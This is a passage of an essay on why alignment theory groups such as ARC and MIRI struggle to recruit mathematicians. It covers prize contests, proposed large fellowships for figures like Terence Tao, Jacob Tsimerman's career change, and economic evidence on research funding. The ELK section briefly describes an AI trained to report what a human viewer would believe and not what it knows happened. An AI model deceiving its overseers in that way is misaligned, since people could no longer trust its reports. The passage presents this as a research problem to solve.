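ARC was less successful at explaining why outsiders should care. One reader of the 2023 advertisement could not see why anyone should drop other work for ARC's problems. ARC's main paper at the time, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, covered possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in its last appendix. The reader felt that applicants had to trust a vision ARC had not yet set out. An ARC researcher called this a reasonable view and promised a better explanation. Until ARC provided one, offering higher salaries would not remove this reason for mathematicians with other options to stay away.

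### Tests, interviews and visits

In 2022 ARC interviewed candidates remotely one or more times, then gave them a day-long paid work sample. It said it did not mind reading a lot of applications. In 2023 candidates started with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a half-hour non-technical call and a day at the office. ARC aimed to decide within six weeks.

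When a reader asked how hard the test was, ARC replied that the questions were generally easier than olympiad problems and that graduates with a relevant background should be able to attempt them. ARC also said it cared more about research ability than timed puzzles, but that research ability is very hard to assess. ARC could use the test to avoid interviewing people who lacked the mathematics, but not to identify those with research taste.

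ARC responded to that problem by working with people before hiring them. In 2023, visiting researchers came for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite around half of them to stay. It would hire someone directly into a permanent post only if they had a research record that outsiders could judge. ARC's hiring page from late November 2026 describes much the same system. Visits take place year-round and typically last ten weeks, and most of the team joined that way. Direct hires face "significantly higher requirements".

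Neyman's career shows how long this can take. He first interned at the Alignment Research Center in 2022, according to his post on its blog, and a year later ARC listed only three permanent theorists. The physicist's visit came about by chance. He had met Winer at a workshop in New York, and when Winer came to give a talk at Yale, the two went out for pizza and the physicist left with an invitation. ARC advertised openly, but like MIRI it also found people through its researchers' acquaintances.

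ARC paid most full-time staff between $150,000 and $400,000 in both 2022 and 2023, and paid interns $15,000 a month. This was generally more than what MIRI's engineers earned, by Vaniver's estimate, and enough to compete with universities, but AI companies can pay more. Anthropic (2026) offered senior people from quantitative fields the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for a temporary residency, and didn't require a background in machine learning. It wanted people who could frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, which is very close to research taste. So the candidates ARC most needs now have a well-paid alternative that also lets them work on AI safety.

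### How fast visits can build a team

A visiting programme makes a team grow according to a simple formula:

researchers next year = researchers now − departures + (visitors × share invited to stay × share who accept)

Suppose a group starts with five researchers, loses one each year, and hosts visitors for ten weeks at a time. It invites half of its visitors to stay, as ARC expected to, and three-quarters of those invited accept. Apart from the length of the visits and the share of visitors invited to stay, these numbers are invented.

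| Visitors a year | Average number present | Joining each year | Team after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 6 | 20 |

ARC's actual rate of 1.6 arrivals a year is close to the first row. But in 2023 it sometimes had three temporary researchers at once, and keeping three places filled all year would give the growth in the last row. The length of the visits therefore can't explain why ARC stayed small.

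The cost of visits can't explain the slow growth either. At the 2022 intern rate, a ten-week visit costs about $35,000. The hypothetical group needs 2.7 visits for each person who joins, so it spends about $92,000 on visits per hire. A headhunter might have charged MIRI about the same, but the visits also give the group ten weeks of evidence about the person it hires.

Senior researchers' time runs out sooner. ARC's researchers often met with an adviser, for example twice a week. Suppose each person who needs guidance takes five hours of an adviser's week, including preparation, and a group has three advisers who together work 120 hours a week. Three visitors would take 15 of those hours. If six more people joined each year and everyone still needed guidance, the total would reach 45 hours after one year and 75 after two, leaving the advisers less than half their time for research. The group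 could avoid this only if its recruits soon learned to work alone or to advise others.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

In January and February 2022 ARC tried a different way to find people, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief hides the theft of a diamond by putting a screen in front of the camera. The AI may in some sense know that the diamond is gone, but training could teach it to answer as a person watching the video would. The honest answer and the viewer's answer get the same reward as long as people can't see through the trick.

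Entrants had to propose a training method that worked despite every counterexample ARC had described. Some proposed penalising an AI if its answers change abruptly when the world has changed only a little. ARC replied that the AI's internal picture of the world might also change abruptly, as a sentence's meaning does when someone adds the word "not", so an honest AI could be penalised too.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of entries surprised its researchers, and several entries contained ideas that were new to them. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize, which ARC had reserved for proposals that it had not considered and that it found especially promising or hard to break.

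The contest was better at finding people who could understand the problem than people who could solve it. ARC had partly intended this, writing in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that a major purpose was to support people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. Afterwards, he thought he understood ARC's report well enough to nitpick it, but he had no solution that excited him.

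At least one winner, Hilton, later joined ARC's staff. ARC reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid $70,000 to eight of them. Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. By the next year he was a permanent researcher, and he later ran ARC. But he already worked at OpenAI, where Christiano had led alignment research, so ARC might well have recruited him without a contest. The largest first-round prize went to Sam Marks, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, so a contest can bring people into the field without the organisation that paid for it hiring them.

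Reading the contest proposals also took a lot of time. If each of the 197 proposals took two hours to judge and answer, one person would have needed about ten weeks, and ARC had two researchers at the time. ARC admitted that its standards had differed between the two halves of the contest and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. Kokotajlo described this difficulty with buying research.

### A contest that a computer could mark

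ARC's 2026 contest avoided much of that reading by having a program score entries for accuracy. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes earlier prizes as mainly educational or less central to ARC's research, and this one as addressing a problem at the core of its agenda. Entrants receive a network's weights and must estimate each neuron's average output over random inputs, using a fixed amount of computation. The networks are untrained, with random weights, because ARC wants to solve the simplest case before it moves to trained ones.

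The usual approach is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. ARC had already beaten this for very wide networks, but its methods broke down as the number of layers grew. AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, opened a warm-up round in May. The first phase of the main competition began in June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The prizes were $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for the second.

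ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the leading methods in the first phase were mostly variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's could compete better. The second phase closed on 17 October, with winners due to be announced in mid-November.

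Some outsiders did improve ARC's kind of method. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by an entrant with help from AI, summarises 67 forum topics in which competitors discussed their work. Team Puffi reported a mechanistic method with 77 per cent less error than a version of ARC's published approach on networks 32 layers deep. On the same networks, Team Puffi's method still had about eight times the error of a carefully designed sampling method. The census is unofficial and relies largely on what competitors reported, but it suggests that people ARC had neither hired nor supervised could make progress on one of its problems within two months.

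A donor could fund this kind of progress quite cheaply, and ARC did not need to judge each entrant's research taste first. ARC had done the hard part itself, which was finding a problem that was relevant to its agenda and that a computer could score. It is also hard to separate the entrants' talent from the contribution of their software, since ARC encouraged them to use AI models as much as they liked. ARC said it held the contest to get better algorithms and to find out how much AI models could contribute. It did not list recruitment as a reason, though the leading entrants would be obvious people to invite for a visit.

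### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly within months. He announced that it was hiring a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research, and that it would later open another hiring round for researchers.

He thought the AI safety community was undervaluing work like ARC's. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup, and doubted that AI systems would do the necessary conceptual research well enough in time.

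ARC's plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computer program reliably does has a good explanation, which Christiano believes is very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thinks its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

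Christiano made these guesses while recruiting for his own organisation, and they are modest enough that a well-informed person might choose another job. He acknowledged one of the main arguments against joining ARC, which is that existing methods may be able to work in principle but still fail because developers apply them badly, and a capable researcher could try to prevent that instead. If he is right that the community undervalues ARC's work, some of the missing candidates are already doing other safety research. More money for salaries might draw a few of them to ARC, but a convincing result from ARC would probably draw more.

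There is little public sign yet of the growth he expected. In late November 2026, ARC's hiring page still mainly advertised for visiting researchers and named nobody who had joined. It invited expressions of interest from automation engineers but gave no date for hiring any. MATS's *Paul Christiano* lists him as a mentor for ARC. MATS trains new alignment researchers, so this gives ARC another way to meet candidates.

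Outside ARC, Christiano advises the US government one day a week, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In one version of his announcement, he described ARC's research as his main focus for only the next six months.

His forecasts also make slow hiring look harmful. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. A theorist who began a ten-week visit in January 2027 and joined ARC in April would have about seven months of full-time work before the year in his forecast ended.

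### Why ARC stopped hiring

ARC gave no reason when it paused hiring in January 2024. It continued to accept expressions of interest but said it did not plan to process them until it reopened. This suggests that nobody had time to assess applicants or look after new colleagues, since a group short of good candidates would have every reason to look at anyone who wrote in. ARC had shown the same strain in 2022, when it kept taking applications after the round closed but warned that replies might be slow.

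Money is a less likely explanation. At the advertised rates, salaries for three theorists came to between $450,000 and $1.2 million a year, and five would cost at most $2 million. In 2022 ARC paid $274,000 in prizes, enough to employ another researcher for a year at about the middle of its salary range. ARC mentioned no shortage of funds in its hiring announcements. A grant that fell through could still have forced a pause without ARC saying so, but nothing else in its behaviour suggests this.

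ARC then had even less senior time available. Christiano went into government in 2024, and by 2026 Xu was no longer full-time, so two of the three people who could have guided recruits in 2023 had largely gone. ARC still found four full-time theorists, and Neyman wrote in 2025 that it was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since he had first interned there, so the new people were evidently able to do the work. Supervision capacity was probably the smallest number in the hiring formula in 2024, even if few candidates would have met ARC's standard in a larger search.

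Christiano's forecast of rapid growth accompanied his own return, not news of a large grant, which fits this explanation. ARC also had a more concrete agenda by then, so newcomers may need less guidance than they did in 2023. Another $1 million donation in January 2024 could have covered at least two more salaries, but ARC would have needed someone with time to choose the people and work with them.

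## Offers to leading mathematicians

MIRI and ARC mostly chose among people who were already interested in alignment. Some of their supporters wanted to approach the best mathematicians instead and pay them whatever it took. The most common suggestion was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Tao has done important work in many branches of mathematics and won the Fields Medal in 2006, which is awarded every four years to a few outstanding mathematicians under 40. If theoretical alignment has money to spare and lacks only talent, hiring someone like Tao is the obvious thing to try.

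### Five million dollars for a year

Colbourn (2023) gave the most detailed version of the idea in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He proposed an invitation-only fellowship paying about $5 million for a year's work on alignment. It might be open to any Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would want on their "dream team". Contracts could be as short as three months, and he would consider sums as high as $1 billion. He suggested $10 million for Tao and another $5 million for UCLA to keep the university happy.

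Fellows would first come on a two-week retreat with their families. They would spend one week reading and the other talking with alignment researchers, and those who became interested could stay longer. Colbourn would pay for their time whether or not they found anything, though he also considered offering another $5 million for solving a specific problem. Another forum user described a larger scheme that would pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine learning researchers $1 million each for a year and offer a $100 million prize for solving alignment.

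At MIRI's cost of about $490,000 a year for each added researcher, $5 million would employ about ten people for a year. If those ten are at the 95th percentile and the best researchers are 100 times as productive, as Kokotajlo guessed, the fellowship breaks even with a one-in-ten chance of getting one of the best. If the best are only 20 times as productive, it needs a one-in-two chance.

Colbourn looked for an organisation prestigious enough to run the fellowship. A few prominent people expressed interest, but none would take it on. He was about to publish the plan in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the largest funders of AI safety, and Colbourn thought it was a bad time to propose spending so much. By the time he published in March 2023, he believed it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option and cared more about a global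 moratorium on building highly capable AI.

### What people actually tried

Debates about the idea often refer to earlier attempts that failed. Most of the evidence for these attempts is thin.

| Reported attempt | Who reported it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Tao that AI safety was more pressing than pure mathematics | Hassabis, on a podcast | First-hand, but he mentioned no job or salary |
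| Advisers told MIRI that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them | Yudkowsky | Second-hand, and an opinion rather than a trial |
| MIRI found that paying university professors did not work particularly well | Yudkowsky | First-hand, but without names, sums or numbers |
| Leading academics often refused salaries above $500,000 a year | A forum commenter | Apparently second-hand, without names or numbers |
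| Someone well placed was about to contact Tao in June 2022 | Another forum user | Second-hand, and nobody reported a result |

Hassabis said he had told Tao that the Riemann hypothesis might be the best problem in mathematics but AI safety was more urgent. He imagined gathering the world's best scientists once AI came close to a dangerous level, and admitted that he hadn't told Tao the full plan. So they were discussing something Tao might do later, and Tao's answer is not on record.

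Yudkowsky wrote of Tao that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up", which leaves it to Tao to approach MIRI first. The refusals of offers above $500,000 are closer to a real test of whether money can recruit such people, but the commenter said that only a few people had received such offers, mostly in computer science and machine learning, where academics are used to them. The commenter knew nothing about Tao in particular and thought mathematicians might respond differently. The commenter added that some people had reacted badly and that Tao might see a large offer as a kind of bribe.

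In 2022, a LessWrong user drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments before sending it. Readers found it pushy. It told Tao what Hassabis and Yudkowsky wanted him to do and contained no mathematics. One reader warned that every clumsy message would make Tao less likely to answer a good one. The user agreed to hold back after hearing that someone with a better chance would try. Another reader later asked what had happened, but nobody could say.

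There is no public record of anyone offering Tao a specific sum to work on alignment. Some people say such an offer would fail, and they may be right, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Would money move them?

Almost any leading mathematician could earn far more in finance, so those still at universities have in effect turned that money down. For example, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, interned for two months at the trading firm Jane Street as a graduate student, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues but preferred the longer, freer projects of mathematical research.

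Colbourn replied that few people have ever had the chance to refuse a very large sum, and that someone who doesn't want a bigger house might still want to found an institute or pay for a hundred scholarships. He also pointed to mathematicians who had moved to industry. Jim Simons staffed his hedge fund, Renaissance Technologies, largely with mathematicians, and the Chinese company Huawei recruited four Fields medallists. Abhinav Kumar, who helped prove which sphere packing is densest in 24 dimensions, left academia for Renaissance.

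These cases show that companies can hire top mathematicians, but only some of the hires involved a change of subject. Colbourn conceded that Huawei's medallists had stayed close to their earlier research. Renaissance got people to change subjects, but in their new work profits and losses soon showed whether an idea was any good. Mathematicians who moved to alignment theory would have to leave their subject and work without that kind of feedback, and economists have found that it is expensive to get even ordinary scientists to change topics.

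Salary is also not always what attracts the people who do move. The number theorist Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools to verify proofs. Physics Today reported that his salary there is similar to his university pay, though he also has shares in the company, which investors valued at $1.6 billion. A nonprofit like ARC can match the salary but cannot offer shares.

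Spending the money on job security for younger people may answer the objection better than offering $10 million to a professor with tenure. One forum commenter, who had given up on recruiting geniuses, proposed supporting a large number of doctoral students. Funders would promise 80 per cent of them a research post for three to five years and 80 per cent of those a permanent job afterwards, so 64 of every 100 students would get a permanent post. The commenter argued that mathematicians care more about having a stable position before they are 35 than about high pay, and that this is how France keeps excellent mathematicians on modest salaries. The plan would need many supervisors, which alignment theory doesn't have.

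### Would their ability carry over?

Yudkowsky argued that funders can't expect to get great alignment research by paying $5 million each to "legible geniuses", people whose brilliance outsiders can easily verify. Such people come from fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is right, and they might do much worse without that feedback. He doubted that they would know where the real difficulties in alignment are or be able to tell good work from bad. He thought the funders couldn't tell either unless he checked everything himself, which he didn't have the stamina to do.

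Colbourn thought a week of introductory reading might be enough preparation because the field was so young. He saw no point in supervising mathematicians like junior researchers when they were cleverer than their supervisors. He accepted that talent can fail to transfer, citing Michael Jordan, who was a great basketball player but never became a top baseball player. His main reply was that the stakes justified finding out whether theirs would.

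Tsimerman's own training took far longer than a week. He spent his first eight months at Princeton reading, felt overwhelmed, and begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a specific problem. Sarnak gave him a series of very hard ones. Tsimerman would think about each for a few months and come back with nothing, which Sarnak considered useful because it taught his student where the difficulties were. Tsimerman didn't try to show that he could set his own research agenda until after graduate school. So one of the best mathematicians of his generation learned research taste over several years, in an established field, from someone who already had it. A fellow with a one-year contract in alignment would have less time and might not have a comparable mentor.

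Tsimerman later applied tools from number theory to Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, and with two collaborators proved a conjecture there from the 1970s. But he says he looks for areas where his existing tools give him an advantage, and nobody yet knows whether alignment is one of them.

A funder who takes Yudkowsky's point seriously could choose people for a different kind of achievement. Some forum users thought Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, would be a better choice than Tao because he has built his career on giving new areas of mathematics firm foundations, and alignment theory needs something similar. The user who made the case for Scholze was also quite confident that Scholze was too busy to be interested.

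### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

The closest thing to a trial of the idea was OpenAI's hiring of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing. Early in 2022, Aaronson wrote that he would spend time on alignment only if it offered a technical problem he couldn't resist. Readers of his blog then asked what it would take to hire him. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, made him a serious offer, and in June Aaronson announced that he would spend a year there, which became two.

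OpenAI has not published what it paid Aaronson. One forum user understood from Aaronson's blog that he would provisionally consider a year's leave for $500,000, a tenth of what Colbourn proposed. Colbourn thought a serious offer had been enough to recruit him. But Aaronson had followed the debate about AI risk for years and knew many of the people in it, so he was much easier to persuade than a mathematician who had never heard the arguments.

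Aaronson's main product was a method for watermarking the text that a language model writes, so that someone with a secret key can later recognise it. A model writes by giving each possible next word *i* a probability *pᵢ* and then picking one at random. Aaronson replaced the random choice with a calculation. A function that depends on the key and on the preceding words gives each candidate a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1, and the program picks the word with the largest value of

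*rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*)

Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.6. Their scores are about 0.42 and 0.08, so the program picks the first. Over many choices, each word appears as often as its probability requires, and a reader without the key notices nothing. Someone with the key can recalculate the values of *r* and see that they are higher for the chosen words than chance would produce.

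Aaronson's watermark is elegant, and an OpenAI engineer built a working prototype, though OpenAI had not released it in ChatGPT when Aaronson left in 2024. The work shows that a strong theorist can turn a vague request to help with AI safety into a precise problem. The watermark helps people detect cheating and propaganda, but it does not make a highly capable AI system do what people want.

OpenAI had also hoped for progress on that. Aaronson recalled regular calls with Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, who liked the watermark but also wanted a formal definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity. Aaronson had little to report on the definition. This fits Yudkowsky's doubts about legible geniuses quite well, although two years is a short time to define something philosophers have argued about for centuries.

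Aaronson then returned only partly to quantum computing. In a late 2025 talk, he described a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving for a group at Texas that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, and he was looking for doctoral students to join it. He also became one of ARC's collaborators. A single offer in 2022 therefore helped give the field a senior theorist who can train others, which may matter more than anything he produced at OpenAI.

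### Tsimerman changes career

In 2026, mathematicians' prospects changed for reasons unrelated to alignment funders. Early in the year, AI systems began to prove increasingly sophisticated results, and in May an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By the summer, AI systems were solving long-standing problems seemingly every week, as the science journalist Karmela Padavic-Callaghan wrote in *World’s best mathematicians discuss AI with me* (2026). Mathematicians told one another that they were "crashing out", and Coda Story reported fears that AI would take their jobs and leave none for their students.

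Tsimerman won his Fields Medal on 23 July and announced the same day that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he regards AI safety as the most important question of our time and thought an AI company was the best place for him to work on it. He had told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because they might be training for a career that would no longer exist. He most loves being the first to solve hard problems, and he was not sure the work would mean enough to him if machines always solved them first.

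BetaKit, Quanta Magazine and Padavic-Callaghan did not report pay as one of his reasons. This is only weak evidence that pay was not decisive, since few people volunteer that they changed jobs for the money, and OpenAI can pay much more than a university. His earlier choice of mathematics over finance is better evidence. He was also worried about AI before the theorem-proving results of 2026, having co-written a paper in 2025 on the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone.

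Tsimerman's move counts against part of what MIRI's advisers said. He told Padavic-Callaghan that he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt compelled to switch because the risks were so great. So a mathematician at Tao's level can decide to work on a problem he enjoys less. He seems to have switched because he thought the problem was urgent and his old career was losing its point, and a donor can't easily buy either belief. The move may be temporary, as TOE (2026), a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the award, described it. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported harsh criticism of the move.

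Less than seven weeks after the prize, Tsimerman announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. It isn't clear whether he kept a post at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported that the institute will develop methods to quantify AI risks. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

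MAISI will run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and aims to teach newcomers the existing theories quickly. This addresses one reader's complaint about Colbourn's plan, that AI safety was more of a social scene than a research community and that many able scientists would not fit in. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman said the field still lacks the right ideas for safe superintelligence. He also said, contrary to Yudkowsky, that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" working without known answers.

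Tao responded differently to the same events and is worried about a different problem. He told Padavic-Callaghan that AI had caused a deep crisis of practices and values in mathematics, and he wanted mathematicians to organise and defend the creation of knowledge against a race to produce theorems. He has not made Tsimerman's choice, and ignorance can't explain why, because he has thought hard about AI and experimented with it.

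### Are there problems to give them?

When Colbourn's idea was first discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked somebody at MIRI about it. The participant reported being told that AI safety had no good, precise mathematical questions for leading mathematicians to work on. Money might lead them to notice that interesting questions could exist, but it probably would not make them change focus. This objection became more pressing in 2026, when mathematicians started asking what they should do.

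In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an academic mathematician described colleagues who had heard warnings about AI with disbelief a year earlier and now also wanted to know what to do about them. The writer said that top mathematicians, some of whom had led research groups for decades, were going to OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. The writer mainly wanted to dissuade them from this, and called recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal". The writer had already convinced about 20 acquaintances that the risk was above 5 per cent.

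Readers disagreed about whether such recruits could be useful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, did not think anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, people tend to move to something easier rather than live with a large unresolved question for years while keeping their basic assumptions open to change. He thought that even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. He admitted that he might be deluded, and suggested that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence instead.

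Another commenter found the open problems of agent foundations either too vague or too hard. Tiling agents, Demski's subject, requires proofs about arbitrary computer programs, which are so varied that few general statements about them can be proved. Other problems have no agreed formulation. For instance, a decision theory may need an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and somebody has to work out the philosophy of such cases before a mathematician can prove anything about them. A working mathematician who had occasionally tried these problems agreed with the commenter.

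Their opponents named places where a mathematician could start at once, including ARC, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, Resolution and the mathematical programme of ARIA, a British government research funder. The claim that alignment has no well-posed problems is out of date. ARC has had precise problems since 2023, and outsiders in its 2026 contest improved its methods within two months.

But even a complete solution for the contest's random networks would leave ARC far from one for trained models. Leaving out whatever makes alignment hard to define can produce a precise problem, but solving it may not help with alignment. Benson-Tilsen's complaint is about these omissions. In the early 2010s, MIRI tried to turn alignment into attractive mathematical puzzles. When one reader asked whether this had ever won over a doubter or produced clearly useful work, nobody in the discussion gave an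 example.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, is trying again on a much larger scale. While he was writing a survey, *Math for AI Safety: An Invitation for Mathematicians*, the AI models Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he organised into eight research agendas. He said in the discussion that he had posted them online that day as a place for mathematicians to collaborate, and called the collection very much a work in progress.

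There is little sign so far that anyone has used Levine's list of problems. The one direct reply to him came from a reader who remembered his name from a high school project on chip-firing, a kind of mathematical game, and was glad the collection existed. The notes to Tsimerman's podcast interview link to a website called Math For AI Safety, so some listeners may have found such problems there, but nobody has publicly announced a solution. The way Levine made the list also suggests that problems are no longer scarce. If AI models can write 100 pages of them, a newcomer needs someone who can identify the few worth spending a year on.

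Mathematicians' interest in AI safety was growing even before the shocks of 2026. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a programme of nearly six weeks at the end of 2025, was based on the view that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. By the summer of 2026, Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications, according to a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* by a mathematical physicist who was leaving academia for AI safety. The team had received too many, and its hiring managers were spending their time on less developed parts of the organisation.

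That is one applicant's account, and few of the applicants may have research taste. But it describes a different shortage from the one Colbourn wanted to fix with $5 million salaries. Mathematicians were now applying without such offers, and nobody had time to assess them. For the price of one of his fellowships, a funder could pay about ten people for a year to read applications and guide newcomers, if it could find ten who know which problems matter.

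## What extra research money did in other sciences

Governments have spent far more on research than any donor has on alignment theory, and economists have measured what increases in that spending produced. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government funds a large part of research and development (R&D).

### Raises for existing scientists

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared federal R&D spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. The data covered 1968 to 1994, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999). At least half of federal research money went to military projects during the Cold War, so extra spending should have raised pay mainly in the occupations those projects used. Aeronautical, mechanical,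 metallurgical and electrical engineers did earn more when spending rose, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay in both groups.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reported that federal R&D spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy between 1980 and 1984. By Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. If total spending on each group's pay also rose by 11 per cent, the number of physicists would have grown by about 4.5 per cent (1.11 ÷ 1.062 ≈ 1.045), and more than half of the extra money would have gone on raises. For aeronautical engineers, the share would have been a little under half. Both shares are rough, since a defence build-up probably raised spending on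 these two groups by more than the average.

Goolsbee concluded that a significant fraction of extra research spending goes into higher wages, and that standard estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme that seemed to buy 100 units of research bought only 67 to 77. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money had gone into pay. The raises also made research more expensive for companies without federal money, which had to compete for the same people. Alignment nonprofits have a similar problem when AI companies bid for theorists.

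### The arithmetic of supply elasticity

Supply elasticity, or how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay, determines how a bigger budget divides between raises and new hires. If the number of researchers, *L*, grows in proportion to *w*^*e*, where *w* is pay and *e* is the elasticity, then total spending, *w* × *L*, grows in proportion to *w*^(1 + *e*). Doubling spending therefore multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1 + *e*)) and the number of researchers by 2^(*e*/(1 + *e*)).

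| Elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in researchers | Cost of each added researcher, in old salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | nobody added |
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 1.7 |

If a field has 100 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, a donor who adds $20 million doubles its budget. With an elasticity of 0.25, the field gains 15 people at about $1.3 million a year each, because most of the money goes on raises for the first 100. With an elasticity of 2, it gains 59 people at about $340,000 each. The formula assumes that newcomers and existing staff earn the same. A group could offer newcomers more, but it might then lose existing staff.

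Elasticity is higher over ten years than over one. Higher pay can bring some people back from other jobs within months, but a student who chooses science because of it may need four years for a first degree and another four to eight for a doctorate. The extra entrants also accumulate from year to year. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each year 5% leave and five people join. Pay then rises by a quarter, and the number joining doubles to ten a year. The field has 105 researchers after one year and 140 after ten, so the elasticity is about 0.2 over the first year and 1.5 over the decade. A long training period would delay the increase.

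A donor who takes seriously Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year should give more weight to the first figure, because the people who account for the much higher ten-year figure might arrive too late.

Even over a decade, the supply of scientists and engineers depends on more than pay. Romer found that doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, as American universities expanded their graduate programmes. Foreign students accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The number of first degrees in engineering was no higher in 1995 than in 1981, though demand for engineers was strong.

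Part of the reason may be that students did not know what they would earn. Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none supplied its graduates' salaries, whereas seven of ten business schools did. Higher pay does little to attract students who don't know about it, which was also a problem for alignment theory in 2022.

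### Which pool of people?

Goolsbee's result applies poorly to a field of a few dozen people. He studied whole occupations, and a country can't quickly employ many more physicists than it has. Alignment theory could hire 50 mathematicians without noticeably affecting mathematicians' pay. If most good mathematicians could do the work, supply would be very elastic and the field would hardly have to raise pay to hire more of them. If only 20 people in the world can do it and all of them already do, elasticity is close to zero and extra money will only raise their pay. Disagreements about whether money helps alignment theory are often about how many people can do the work, and wage data from physics can't settle that.

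A single employer also faces a different elasticity from its whole field, because it can hire people away from competitors. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, estimated this elasticity for inventors at American listed companies, using the companies' patents and financial statements. Companies may raise pay because they want more inventors or because inventors have become reluctant to work for them, so Lehr used stock market returns to isolate changes in companies' demand for inventors. An average company that cut inventors' pay by 10 per cent would lose about 26 per cent of them, an elasticity of about 2.6. The elasticity was about 1.5 for companies with large research staffs, while those with small staffs could apparently hire as many inventors as they wanted at the going rate.

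Most inventors who leave one company presumably go to another. In Lehr's model of the whole economy, the effect on total R&D employment is much smaller. It would rise by about 5 per cent if companies stopped using their market power to hold down inventors' pay.

ARC is similar in size to the small companies, but its work is more specialised and few people already do it. If ARC doubled its salaries, it might well attract theorists from other alignment groups. ARC would then have several new hires, but the total number of people working on complete-solution agendas would stay the same.

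### The doubling of the NIH budget

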